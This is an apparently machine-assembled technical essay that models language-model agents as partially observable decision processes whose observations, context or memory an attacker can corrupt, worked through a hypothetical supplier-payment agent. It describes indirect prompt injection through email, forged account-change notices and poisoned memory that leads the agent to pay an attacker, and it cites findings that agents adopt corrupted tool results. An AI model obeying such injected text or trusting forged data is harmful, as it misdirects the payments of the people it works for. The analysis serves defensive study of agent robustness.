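# Modelling Language-Model Agents as Partially Observable Decision Processes When Their Context Can Be Corrupted

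## Hidden states, beliefs and the agent loop

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as searching the web, reading email, running code or making a payment. The result of each action comes back to the model as text, and the model chooses again. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a much older mathematical framework for choosing actions step by step when the facts that matter are hidden and the decision-maker sees only imperfect signs of them.

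Partially observable decision processes suit language-model agents fairly well, because an agent rarely has direct access to the facts its task depends on and instead relies on documents about them. Other people write many of those documents, and some of those people may want the agent to do the wrong thing. Context corruption is any change to an agent's observations, context or memory made by someone who is not entitled to steer it. We first need to model an agent whose sources are honest to understand what such a change does.

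### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message for the user instead.

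In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent pays a company's suppliers. An employee asks it to pay an invoice. The agent opens the invoice, searches the inbox for recent messages from the supplier, and then has to decide whether to send the money to the bank account on file or a new one. By that point its context, the text the model receives at that step, holds the employee's request, the invoice and the search results.

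*AgentSys* (2026), a paper on how agents manage memory, defines the context after round k as cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ, where τₖ is the trace of that round and ⊕ means appending it to the end. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, and each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. A sentence that enters the prompt at the second call is therefore normally still there at the twentieth.

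A model can process only a limited number of tokens (the units into which it divides text) in one call, and Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the original. The context can therefore differ from the full history of what happened, even when nobody is attacking.

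The parts of the context also differ in who wrote them. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to resist manipulation, treats the system prompt, tool menu and user's request as trusted. In its setting, only the observations, such as search results, emails and replies from other software, come from outside the agent's trust boundary.

### The decision process

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce POMDPs with a robot in an office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, and to its sensors a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot has a map but no certain knowledge of where on the map it is. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write the same model for language-model agents as a tuple of eight items, (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, μ₀):

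- S is the set of hidden states, the facts that determine what happens next.
- A is the set of actions.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state becomes s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the observation kernel, the probability of observation o given the action and the state that results from it.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
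- γ, at least 0 and less than 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.
- μ₀ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the agent could read the state directly, O and Z would be unnecessary and the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

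The history at time t is the sequence of past actions and observations, hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A policy assigns a probability to each action given any history. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at time t multiplied by γᵗ.

Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the difficulty to different states that can produce the same observation and to noisy sensors that can produce different observations of the same state. The payment agent faces both problems. An old invoice looks the same whether or not the supplier has since moved its account, and a message saying the account has moved may be a clerk's mistake.

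This is why the latest observation is not enough to act on. Spaan borrows a small example in which two states look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −r. The two actions swap roles between the states. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and receive r at every step after the first. An agent without memory always receives the same observation, so under a fixed rule it repeats one action and receives −r at every step after the first. With r = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent with memory collects at least 8, and an agent that could see the state would collect 10. Without memory, the best fixed rule collects −8 and choosing at random collects 0 on average.

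An observation in a POMDP can be text as well as a sensor reading. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) covers simulated environments such as the game Zork, where the agent reads a description of its surroundings and types a command. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to act as a POMDP policy that takes the goal, the history and the current observation as input. Later that year, *ReAct* (2022) added language to the set of actions, so the agent could write out its reasoning as an action. By 2024 the description needed little justification, and *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) simply states that a POMDP can model a language agent's task, with a reward of 1 for success and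 0 otherwise.

### Updating a belief

Histories grow without limit, which makes them hard to plan with. The standard solution is to compress the history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. In symbols, bₜ(s) = Pr(sₜ = s | hₜ, μ₀).

After each action a and observation o, two steps turn the old belief b into a new belief b′. The prediction step asks where the action is likely to have left the world, before taking the observation into account:

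p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The correction step multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of the observation in that state, then rescales:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × p(s′) / N

N is the sum of Z(o | s′, a) × p(s′) over all states s′. It equals the overall probability of receiving o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The full update first predicts the probability of each next state, then applies Bayes' rule to those predictions.

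Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of the other squares and tries to move east. It moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, but stays in place if the move would take it into the wall at either end. After the move, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are about 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then observes that it is not on the goal, which rules out the third square. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

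The order of the steps matters. Chattopadhayay and Halder admit that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step, an omission that gives wrong answers whenever an action can change the state.

### The invoice, with an honest inbox

In the payment agent example, we assume for now that nobody writes to the inbox intending to deceive. The hidden state has two values, depending on whether the supplier has changed its bank account. The company puts the probability of a change at 0.05, based on past experience.

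The agent searches the inbox and finds an email reporting that the supplier's account has changed. Such an email turns up with probability 0.95 if the account has changed and 0.01 if it has not. A false report might occur because someone in the supplier's office used the wrong template.

Searching an inbox does not move anyone's bank account, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities where they were. The correction step does the rest:

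| Hidden state | Predicted probability | Probability of the email | Product | Product ÷ 0.0570 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.83 |
| Not changed | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.17 |

The products sum to 0.0570, so one email raises the belief from 0.05 to 0.0475 / 0.0570 = 0.83.

Odds make it easier to see why the jump is so large. Before the email, the odds of a change were 1 to 19. The email is 95 times as likely after a real change as without one (0.95 / 0.01), so the odds become 95 to 19, or 5 to 1. The ratio is this large mostly because mistaken emails are rare. If they arrived with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, the ratio would fall to 19 and the belief would rise only to 0.50. The result therefore depends most on how often the inbox is wrong, and an attacker who can write to the inbox changes that rate.

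Failing to find such an email would also have been evidence. The likelihood of that result would have been 0.05 with a change and 0.99 without one, so the belief in a change would have dropped from 0.05 to about 0.003.

A second email reporting the change would multiply the odds by 95 again and bring the belief to 0.998, but only if errors in the two emails are independent. The observation kernel makes each observation depend only on the current state and the last action. If one clerk's mistake produced both emails, the second adds almost no evidence, and a correct model would have to include the clerk's mistake in the hidden state.

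### Why the belief is enough

An agent can discard its whole history and keep only its belief, a small set of probabilities, without losing any information it needs to choose actions. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

Suppose two histories lead to the same belief b, and the agent considers some action a. The expected immediate reward is Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a), which is the same after both histories. The probability of each next observation depends only on b, a, T and Z, so it is also the same. For each observation, the update produces the same next belief, so the argument repeats at every later step. Any plan, including one that branches on later observations, therefore has the same expected return after either history, and the same plans are optimal after both.

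This turns the original problem into a Markov decision process in which the belief plays the part of the state. Writing V(b) for the best expected return obtainable from belief b, and b′ for the updated belief after action a and observation o:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

The equation is usually very hard to solve. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite results showing that finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard (widely thought to require more than polynomial time) over a finite number of steps and undecidable over an infinite number. The theory provides a standard for good behaviour that practical agents can at best approximate.

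The belief has to be the whole probability distribution over states. Kaelbling and colleagues reject keeping only the most probable state, because a good decision also depends on how unsure the agent is. The most likely story about the supplier is the same at a probability of 0.83 as at 0.998, but at 0.83 a phone call may be worth the delay. In a POMDP, such a call is an action like any other, and its small delay is worthwhile if the answer is likely to change what the agent does next.

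All of this describes an ideal calculation. In practice, a language-model agent passes text to a model and gets an action back, and the model may or may not contain anything that resembles b.

### How the context can be corrupted

The sufficiency result assumes that the agent has a correct model of how the world changes and how observations arise. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief gives the true probabilities because the agent computes it from such a model. If Z is wrong, the same calculation can assign a high probability to a false state. The compression can then also discard evidence of a forgery, such as an odd sender address, because the model treats it as irrelevant. Context corruption undermines this assumption and takes three main forms.

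In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent is going to read. In the payment case, an email might contain an instruction to send the money to a particular account. Dhouib and colleagues study a version in which the attacker controls the output of one or more tools but cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, so the clean and corrupted contexts differ only in the observations. Ignoring every instruction in the observations would be a poor defence, because tool outputs often contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow to finish the job, such as a request to enter a confirmation code that has just arrived by email.

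False data can mislead the agent without containing any orders. One example is a forged notice that the supplier has moved its account. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security threats to agents, describes this in POMDP terms as an adversary supplying observations meant to drive the agent's belief as far as possible from the true state. An agent that never obeyed embedded instructions would still be exposed, because treating the notice as evidence is part of its work. An injected order, by contrast, need not change any belief about the supplier. It succeeds if the model gives a line in an email the authority of the employee's request, which is a fault in the policy. An ideal Bayesian agent would treat the order as another observation and assign it a likelihood as usual.

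Poisoned memory is corruption that outlasts the session in which it arrived. It can affect the many agents that save notes and retrieve them later. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, the agent retrieves from the memory left by the previous session before each new one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines an agent that automatically converts incoming emails into stored memories, a case close to the payment agent's.

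Other classifications differ slightly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* lists six classes of attack, including hidden instructions aimed at the agent's perception, slanted or authoritative-sounding content aimed at its reasoning, and poisoned documents aimed at its memory. These three closely match the previous classification, but not exactly, because slanted content can mislead without being false.

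The forms also combine. Suppose the payment agent reads a forged notice in March and saves the new account number in a note about the supplier. In April, an employee submits a genuine invoice. The inbox now contains only genuine mail, but the agent retrieves the note and pays the wrong account.

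## Specifying the process for a tool-using agent

The definition of a POMDP does not specify whether the note that misled the payment agent in April is part of the world or part of the agent. Whoever writes the model makes that choice and several like it, and some of the options leave no way to describe a false document.

### What belongs in the hidden state

Under the Markov assumption, the hidden state must contain everything, apart from the action, that affects the next state, the next observation or the reward. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), a framework for training agents on scientific tasks, gives the example of an agent that runs code. The state includes the file system, package versions, environment variables and hardware, but the agent sees only the program's output message.

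If an agent has to find out what its user wants, the state must include the user's intent as well as files and services, because intent affects the reward. For example, cancelling an order can be right for one customer and wrong for another with an identical order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, hides both the company's database and the state of a simulated user, which consists of a private instruction and the conversation so far. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) writes the hidden state as the product of the database state and the user state. The database tools are deterministic, but the user's replies vary because a language model generates them.

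Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, define a separate space for goals and pass the goal directly to the planning step. This is simpler, but it requires another step, where the agent infers what the user meant and may get it wrong.

If a tool can behave differently from its description, the state should also include its real behaviour. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes each tool's actual implementation and each service's health. A model without these variables cannot distinguish a search that found nothing from a search service that was down.

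The state is far too large to write out. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of a company workspace with millions of files, which would not fit in a context. The size is less of a problem because the agent never has to store the state. The modeller needs it to specify what is true when the agent's documents are wrong.

### Reasoning, memory and reward

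*ReAct* treats written reasoning as an action. Narayanan and colleagues count only interactions with the external environment as actions, and put reasoning and memory retrieval inside the policy. Under their definition, a ReAct agent's policy has two random steps, one that samples reasoning and one that samples a tool call.

Treating reasoning as an action makes it convenient to penalise each reasoning step or train the agent to decide when to reason. For studying corruption, it is better to treat reasoning as part of the policy. An attacker who can write only to the inbox changes an observation, and the policy turns that observation into reasoning. Separating the observation from the reasoning shows where the false text entered.

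It is less clear where memory belongs in the model, and papers treat it differently. Narayanan and colleagues make it part of the agent's own state, along with past observations and actions. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, adds a separate memory space to the POMDP, with its own starting distribution and update rule. Lin and colleagues update an external memory first and then use it to update the belief.

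The working context fits inside the agent because the agent's program assembles it at each step. A long-term store that outlasts the session fits better in the environment. Reading a saved note then gives the agent an observation which, like any other, can be false. If the store were part of the policy, a forged note would look like a fault in the agent's reasoning.

The reward often comes from a single check at the end. Yao and colleagues multiply two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and the second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain all the necessary information. They acknowledge that an agent can pass despite behaving improperly, for example by processing a return the customer never confirmed.

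*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose tools change over time, uses a looser check, under which the agent succeeds if its changes to the database include all the required ones. An agent that paid the supplier correctly and then sent a second payment to an attacker would still succeed, so a check designed for honest mistakes can miss the harm that matters most under attack.

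*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, checks the whole trajectory as well as the final records. A reward that depends on the whole trajectory can be written as R(s, a) only if the state contains a log of past events. *τ²-Bench* (2025) handles this by defining the state as the underlying databases together with a log of all actions, observations and messages.

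### Three formulations compared

Narayanan and colleagues call their model a language decision process, meaning a POMDP whose actions and observations are text. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) models a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and calls skills such as grasping an object. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) studies agents that choose from a huge catalogue of tools, only a few of which matter for the task.

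| Part of the model | Narayanan and colleagues | Bernat and colleagues | Majumdar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuple | (V, S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ), where V is the alphabet | (S, A, O, T, Ω, ρ₀) | Same ingredients, no single tuple |
| Hidden state | s, whatever makes T Markov | s = (w, z, k): physical world, current task, known attributes | s, left general |
| Action | A string of text | A reply, with or without a tool call | A set of at most B tools out of M |
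| Observation | A string of text | k, plus an instruction or tool feedback | o, left general |
| Observation kernel | Z, deterministic in every environment they use | Ω, possibly random or incomplete | O, depends on the state |
| Reward | R(s, a), discounted by γ | A yes-or-no completion signal | r(s, a) minus the cost of the tools |
| Kept by the agent | ξ, past observations and actions | m = f(h), any processing of the history | x = φ(h), and an approximate belief |

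The second column is the most useful for locating corruption. Bernat and colleagues split each turn into four steps. The tool call changes the physical world w, an event q arrives, the task z updates and the attributes k update:

p(s′, o′ | s, a) = T_w(w′ | w, a) × Ω_q(q′ | w′, k, a) × T_z(z′ | z, q′) × T_k(k′ | k, q′, a)

Under T_z, a user's instruction can change the goal or the rules of the task, but feedback from a tool never can. For the payment agent, this means a forged email cannot change what the employee wants. An agent that obeys an order in the email has treated tool feedback as an instruction. The rule depends on being able to tell the two kinds of event apart, which injected instructions make difficult.

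The function f covers cutting, summarising and retrieving the history, so the model represents a bad summary separately from a bad observation.

Majumdar leaves the inside of the language model out altogether. It turns the history into a representation, and its quality enters through a single number, the belief error e. This is the largest value, over all times t, of Σₛ |b̂ₜ(s) − bₜ(s)|, where bₜ is the correct belief and b̂ₜ the agent's. The loss compared with the best policy of the same type then satisfies:

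loss ≤ error from learning which tools matter + C × e + approximation error

C = Lᵣ / (1 − γ) + γ × Rₘₐₓ × Lₚ / (1 − γ)²

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible size of a reward. Lᵣ limits how fast the expected reward can change with the belief, and Lₚ does the same for the probabilities of the next belief. The learning error grows only with the square root of log M, so even a very large catalogue adds little to it.

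The belief term is a much bigger problem. With γ = 0.9 and the other three constants set to 1, C is 100. Returns then lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20, and the bound is uninformative once e reaches 0.2. This happens when an agent assigns a tenth of its probability to the wrong states.

The payment agent also shows that no finite Lₚ can satisfy the condition. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.05 that the account has changed. After it searches the inbox, its belief will be either 0.83 or 0.0027. If it starts at 0.06, its belief will be either 0.86 or 0.0032. The two cases share no next belief, so by Majumdar's measure the distributions over next beliefs are as far apart as possible, however close the starting beliefs are. A measure that counted nearby beliefs as close might make the argument work, but the constant would need a new derivation.

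Separating belief error from tool choice still helps us analyze false data, but it helps less with injected instructions, which can leave the agent's belief unchanged.

### What the formulations assume about tools

All three formulations simplify how tools behave, in four main ways.

- **Fixed behaviour.** The basic models all use rules that stay the same over time, although Majumdar has an extension in which the relevant tools drift. Qiao and colleagues hold the tools fixed within an episode but rename, split or merge them between versions, and leave some descriptions out of date. The best system they tested completed 42.3% of tasks. That figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the changes.

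- **Honest results.** When observations are deterministic, as in *Aviary*, a tool reports exactly what is there. This does not make the contents true, since a search that returns a perfect copy of a forged email meets the condition. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models corrupted results from web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, agents adopted more than a third of the corrupted results for every tool, and 68.0% for web search. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the right answer.

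- **Known failure modes.** Bernat and colleagues allow noisy feedback, but draw the failures from a list that includes failed grasps and missed detections. Training on such failures raised the rate at which their robot policy recovered from errors in simulation from 14.17% to 26.25%. They also chose the simulated failures so that at least one way of finishing the task remained. An attacker has no reason to do that, or to keep to the list.

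- **Independent calls.** Majumdar's basic model adds up the separate contributions of the tools in a set. An extension allows pairs that are useful only together, such as one tool that retrieves a document and another that analyses it. Neither version covers two tools that repeat the same false source, where the second result seems to confirm the first.

Majumdar allows for corruption in the training data, provided that it affects fewer than half of the batches. This protects what the agent learns from its logs, but it doesn't protect the agent from a false email that arrives while it is working.

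### The invoice agent in full

The payment agent's process can now be written as a tuple, (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, μ₀), again with invented numbers:

- S contains states s = (c, d, n, u, g). These are whether the supplier has changed its account, the documents in the inbox, the agent's saved notes, what the employee wants and how the tools really behave.
- A contains opening the invoice, searching the inbox, reading the notes, saving a note, phoning the supplier, paying the old account and paying the new one. Reasoning is part of the policy.
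- O contains every text these actions can return, including error messages.
- T leaves the state alone when the agent reads or phones. Saving a note changes n, and either payment ends the episode.
- Z is deterministic. A search returns the email reporting a new account if the inbox contains it, reading the notes returns n, and the phone call reveals c.
- R is 1 for paying the supplier's real account, −20 for paying any other, −0.05 for the phone call and 0 for everything else.
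- γ is 0.99.
- μ₀ gives a probability of 0.05 that the account has changed. The inbox contains the email with probability 0.95 if it has and 0.01 if it has not. With probability 1, the notes are empty, the employee wants the supplier paid and the tools work as described.

When the hidden state had only two values, the error rates were part of the observation function Z. Including the inbox in the state moves them to the initial distribution μ₀. One search still raises the belief to 0.83, but a second search is now certain to return the same email, so it does not change the belief. Under the two-valued model, the repeated email would have counted as new evidence.

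After the email, paying the new account is worth about −2.5 on average, because a one-in-six chance of losing 20 outweighs the likely gain of 1. Phoning first and then paying the right account is worth −0.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.94, so the agent should phone.

### When the transcript becomes the state

Calling the transcript "the state" is an easy mistake when specifying such a process. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts with a POMDP whose states are true database contents and user preferences, reduces it to a process over beliefs, and then sets sₜ ≡ hₜ. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) calls the current observation together with the history the "decision state" and denotes it sₜ. This is understandable because, as Chattopadhayay and Halder observe, a typical deployed agent acts on its history and has no explicit belief.

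Using the history this way can be perfectly correct. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* averages over the hidden state to obtain a single model that predicts the next observation from the history. If b is the belief after history h, then:

P(o | h, a) = Σₛ b(s) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × Z(o | s′, a)

The hidden state still appears on the right-hand side. It is a mistake to keep only the left-hand side and treat the transcript as a description of the world. At each step, the agent would then act and receive some text, and the new state would be the old one with that text added. The process would look fully observed, and a false tool result would be an ordinary transition because the model would contain no separate facts about the world that the result could contradict.

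Suppose an attacker would have sent the payment agent the email whether or not the supplier had moved its account. The email is then no evidence of a move, so the correct belief stays at 0.05. Paying the new account is worth 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 20 = −18.95 instead of about −2.5, even though the transcript is identical. In the full tuple, the difference comes from μ₀, where the probability of finding the email despite an unchanged account has risen from 0.01 to 1. In the transcript-only model, the same action in the same state is worth much less, and nothing in the model explains why.

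The mistake also makes any measurement of belief error invalid. An agent that can see its complete transcript knows that "state" exactly, so e is 0 and Majumdar's bound would include no loss from the forged email.

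## Adding an attacker to the observations

The last example assumed an attacker who was certain to write to the inbox. Usually nobody knows whether an attacker is present, so the model needs to include the probability that one is.

### The corrupted kernel

Let ε be the corruption rate, the probability that an attacker controls a given source. Let ν(o | s′, a) be the probability that an attacker in control produces observation o. The corrupted observation kernel mixes the honest one with the attacker's choice:

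Z_ε(o | s′, a) = (1 − ε) × Z(o | s′, a) + ε × ν(o | s′, a)

The belief update works as before, with Z_ε in place of Z. As long as ν stays fixed, the model is still an ordinary POMDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an attacker who alters the agent's observations of the true state. The attacker's rule for choosing false observations becomes the observation kernel. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who is present only some of the time.

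The simpler model with two hidden states is enough for the invoice. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the attacker always writes that the account has changed, whether or not it has.

| Hidden state | Prior | Probability of the email | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955 | 0.0478 | 0.32 |
| Not changed | 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 | 0.1036 | 0.68 |

An agent that assumed an honest inbox would read the same email and assign a probability of 0.83 to a real change. Under that assumption, the email is 95 times as likely after a real change as without one, but it is only 8.8 times as likely when the model includes an attacker.

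More careful clerks would barely raise the belief, because a false notice now has a probability of at least ε, so the ratio can never exceed 1/ε, which is 10 here. Even if the supplier's office never made a mistake, one email could not raise the belief above 0.34. Small corruption rates also lower the belief substantially. It is 0.72 at ε = 0.01 and falls to 0.50 at about ε = 0.04.

Finding no email still lowers the belief to about 0.003. This attacker always writes a notice, so an inbox without one must be uncorrupted.

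The agent needs the probability that the email names the supplier's real account, which is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.1513, or 0.28. This is lower than the 0.32 probability that the supplier has moved its account, because an attacker's email would name the attacker's account even if the supplier had really moved.

### Limits on the attacker

The effect of a corruption rate depends on which sources it covers. Suppose the agent also checks the supplier's web portal, which has the same error rates as the inbox, and finds the same notice there. If neither source is corrupted, the belief is 0.998. If separate attackers each have a 0.1 chance of controlling one source, it is 0.80. If a single attacker controls either both sources or neither, it is 0.32, so the portal adds almost nothing. Similarly, the phone call reveals the truth only if the agent takes the number from the company's own records and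 not from the email.

The modeller must also specify how often the attacker can act. The mixture above treats corruption of the source as independent across observations, but a hijacked inbox normally stays hijacked. To represent this, the modeller can add a hidden state variable for who controls the inbox, with probability ε that an attacker controls it at the start. The result of every later search then depends on that variable. If corruption can survive into later sessions, the modeller also needs a model of memory.

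An attacker who knows whether the supplier has moved can forge a notice when it has not and delete the genuine notice when it has. After an email, the agent's belief that the supplier has moved is 0.29, close to the earlier figure. The change is bigger when the agent finds no email, with a belief of 0.0085 instead of 0.0027. With the rewards given earlier, phoning beats paying the old account once the belief exceeds about 0.003, so an agent facing this attacker should phone every time.

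Finally, the attacker may be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attacker uses the same ν whatever the agent does, so the agent's designer can estimate ν and plan around it. An adaptive attacker studies the policy first and then picks ν, and no single kernel describes that. The modeller instead specifies a set N of permitted attackers and judges a policy π by the worst of them:

worst-case value of π = min over ν in N of E[return | π, ν]

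Some attackers also adapt during the episode, for example by answering the agent's questions. What such an attacker has learned so far affects the next observation, so it belongs in the hidden state.

### State-adversarial decision processes

The standard worst-case model comes from work on robots and video games. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process as (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where p is the transition rule. The agent would see the state s exactly if there were no attacker, but the attacker makes it see ν(s) instead. The agent acts on ν(s), while the true state remains s. In the paper's example, a car steers by a wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

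The perturbation set B(s) contains every false state the attacker may show when the true state is s. These are usually states close to s, such as positions within the GPS's margin of error. Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem can become trivial if the attacker may show any state.

For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst attacker satisfies an adversarial Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × Ṽ(s′)]

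The attacker picks the false state ŝ that leads the agent to the most harmful mixture of actions. The true state s still determines what those actions do. A modeller can compute the damage by repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess, which converges to Ṽ. The attacker faces an ordinary decision problem in which its actions are false observations and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed.

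Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with three states and two actions, where the right action earns 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
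| Always action 1, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2, attacked | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The policy that is best without an attacker fails under attack, because the attacker can always show it a false state that leads it to choose the wrong action for the true one. Choosing actions by coin flip works as well as it did before the attack, because the choice doesn't depend on the observations.

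No stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule that depends only on the current observation, is best in all three states. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always choose action 1, whatever the attacker shows it. But that policy earns 0 from state 1, where choosing by coin flip earns 50.

This result rules out only a policy that is best from every starting state at once. If the starting probabilities μ₀ are known, as they are for the payment agent, a finite problem still has a stationary policy with the highest worst-case average. Memory can also help. In a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can shift a simulated agent's observed position on a grid by one square. The attacker repeatedly steered an agent following the best memoryless policy into a trap. A policy that used the agent's history, computed with the attacker's rule known and fixed, earned close to the full reward.

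### From sensor readings to text

Most attacks in this tradition can change an input only by a limited distance. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write this limit as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input and x′ the altered one. Their ε is the maximum size of the change, not the probability of corruption. The limit makes sense for a camera image because a tiny change to the pixels leaves the scene the same, so a good agent should act the same way.

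Text has no comparable distance. A limit on the number of edited characters would allow an attacker to change one digit of an account number, which sends the money to someone else, but would forbid rewriting the whole email in a friendlier tone, which may change nothing that matters.

The adversarial Bellman equation still applies here because it does not use distance. It requires only a set of permitted false observations, B(s), which the modeller can define by source. For the payment agent, B(s) could contain every possible version of the inbox, with the company's records and the phone line left intact.

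The problem is then nontrivial as long as there is some source the attacker cannot control. If the attacker controlled every source, the agent's best option would be to rely on its prior and pay the old account, which has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05. With one phone line that the attacker does not control, the agent can get 0.94.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a bound that transfers less well. The loss from an attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities across B(s). With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is uninformative once the probabilities differ by about 0.01. If B(s) holds every possible email, the agent can keep the difference that small only by ignoring its inbox, which is safe but discards every genuine notice.

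### A certificate for conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the state-adversarial framework to language models. The setting is jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a harmful answer over several turns. The central quantity is the lowest probability, over all permitted attackers, that the model's replies stay safe for k turns in a row.

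If the model stays safe on each turn with probability at least p, regardless of what happened on earlier turns, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. This bound holds even if the attacker adapts to every reply, but it shrinks quickly. At p = 0.95, it is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

To improve on it, Liu and colleagues group conversations into clusters and certify each cluster separately. They also define "safety persistence", which holds with parameter β if, on every turn, the model has at least probability β of staying safe and keeping most of its safety margin. They report a certified safety of 0.36 over five turns and 0.02 over twenty for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, and 0.55 over five turns for GPT-4o.

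These figures provide little information about corrupted context, because the certificate covers only attackers who edit a reference message by up to five characters, and a typical forged email differs from any honest one by more than that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the framework could handle other kinds of perturbation if someone supplied a guarantee for a single turn, which is the hard part.

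The model also differs from the one it borrows, in which an attack does not change the true state. Here, the transcript is again the state, represented numerically, so the attacker's message becomes part of it.

The improvements also have problems. Persistence requires the model both to stay safe and to keep its margin, so its probability β cannot exceed p, the probability of staying safe alone. This means βᵏ cannot exceed pᵏ, although the paper presents a higher βᵏ as the main benefit. For LLaMA-2, the paper gives β as 0.79 and p as 0.78, which its own definitions rule out. The formula that combines clusters with persistence multiplies the cluster bound by a factor of at most 1, yet the reported combined values are higher than the cluster values (0.36 against 0.34 at five turns).

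The inputs are estimates from about 100 samples per cluster, and sampling edits at random may miss the worst one. Liu and colleagues also report that the models stayed safe more often than the bound required under attacks that escalate gradually. However, they used fixed templates, which they acknowledge are weaker than the original adaptive attack, and a bound of 0.02 is easy to exceed.

### Random error and chosen error

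Long chains of tool calls accumulate mistakes even without an attacker. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) study how fast this happens. They give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1, based on missing or wrong facts and on how much its meaning differs from a reference answer, and add the scores over T calls to get the total distortion D(T).

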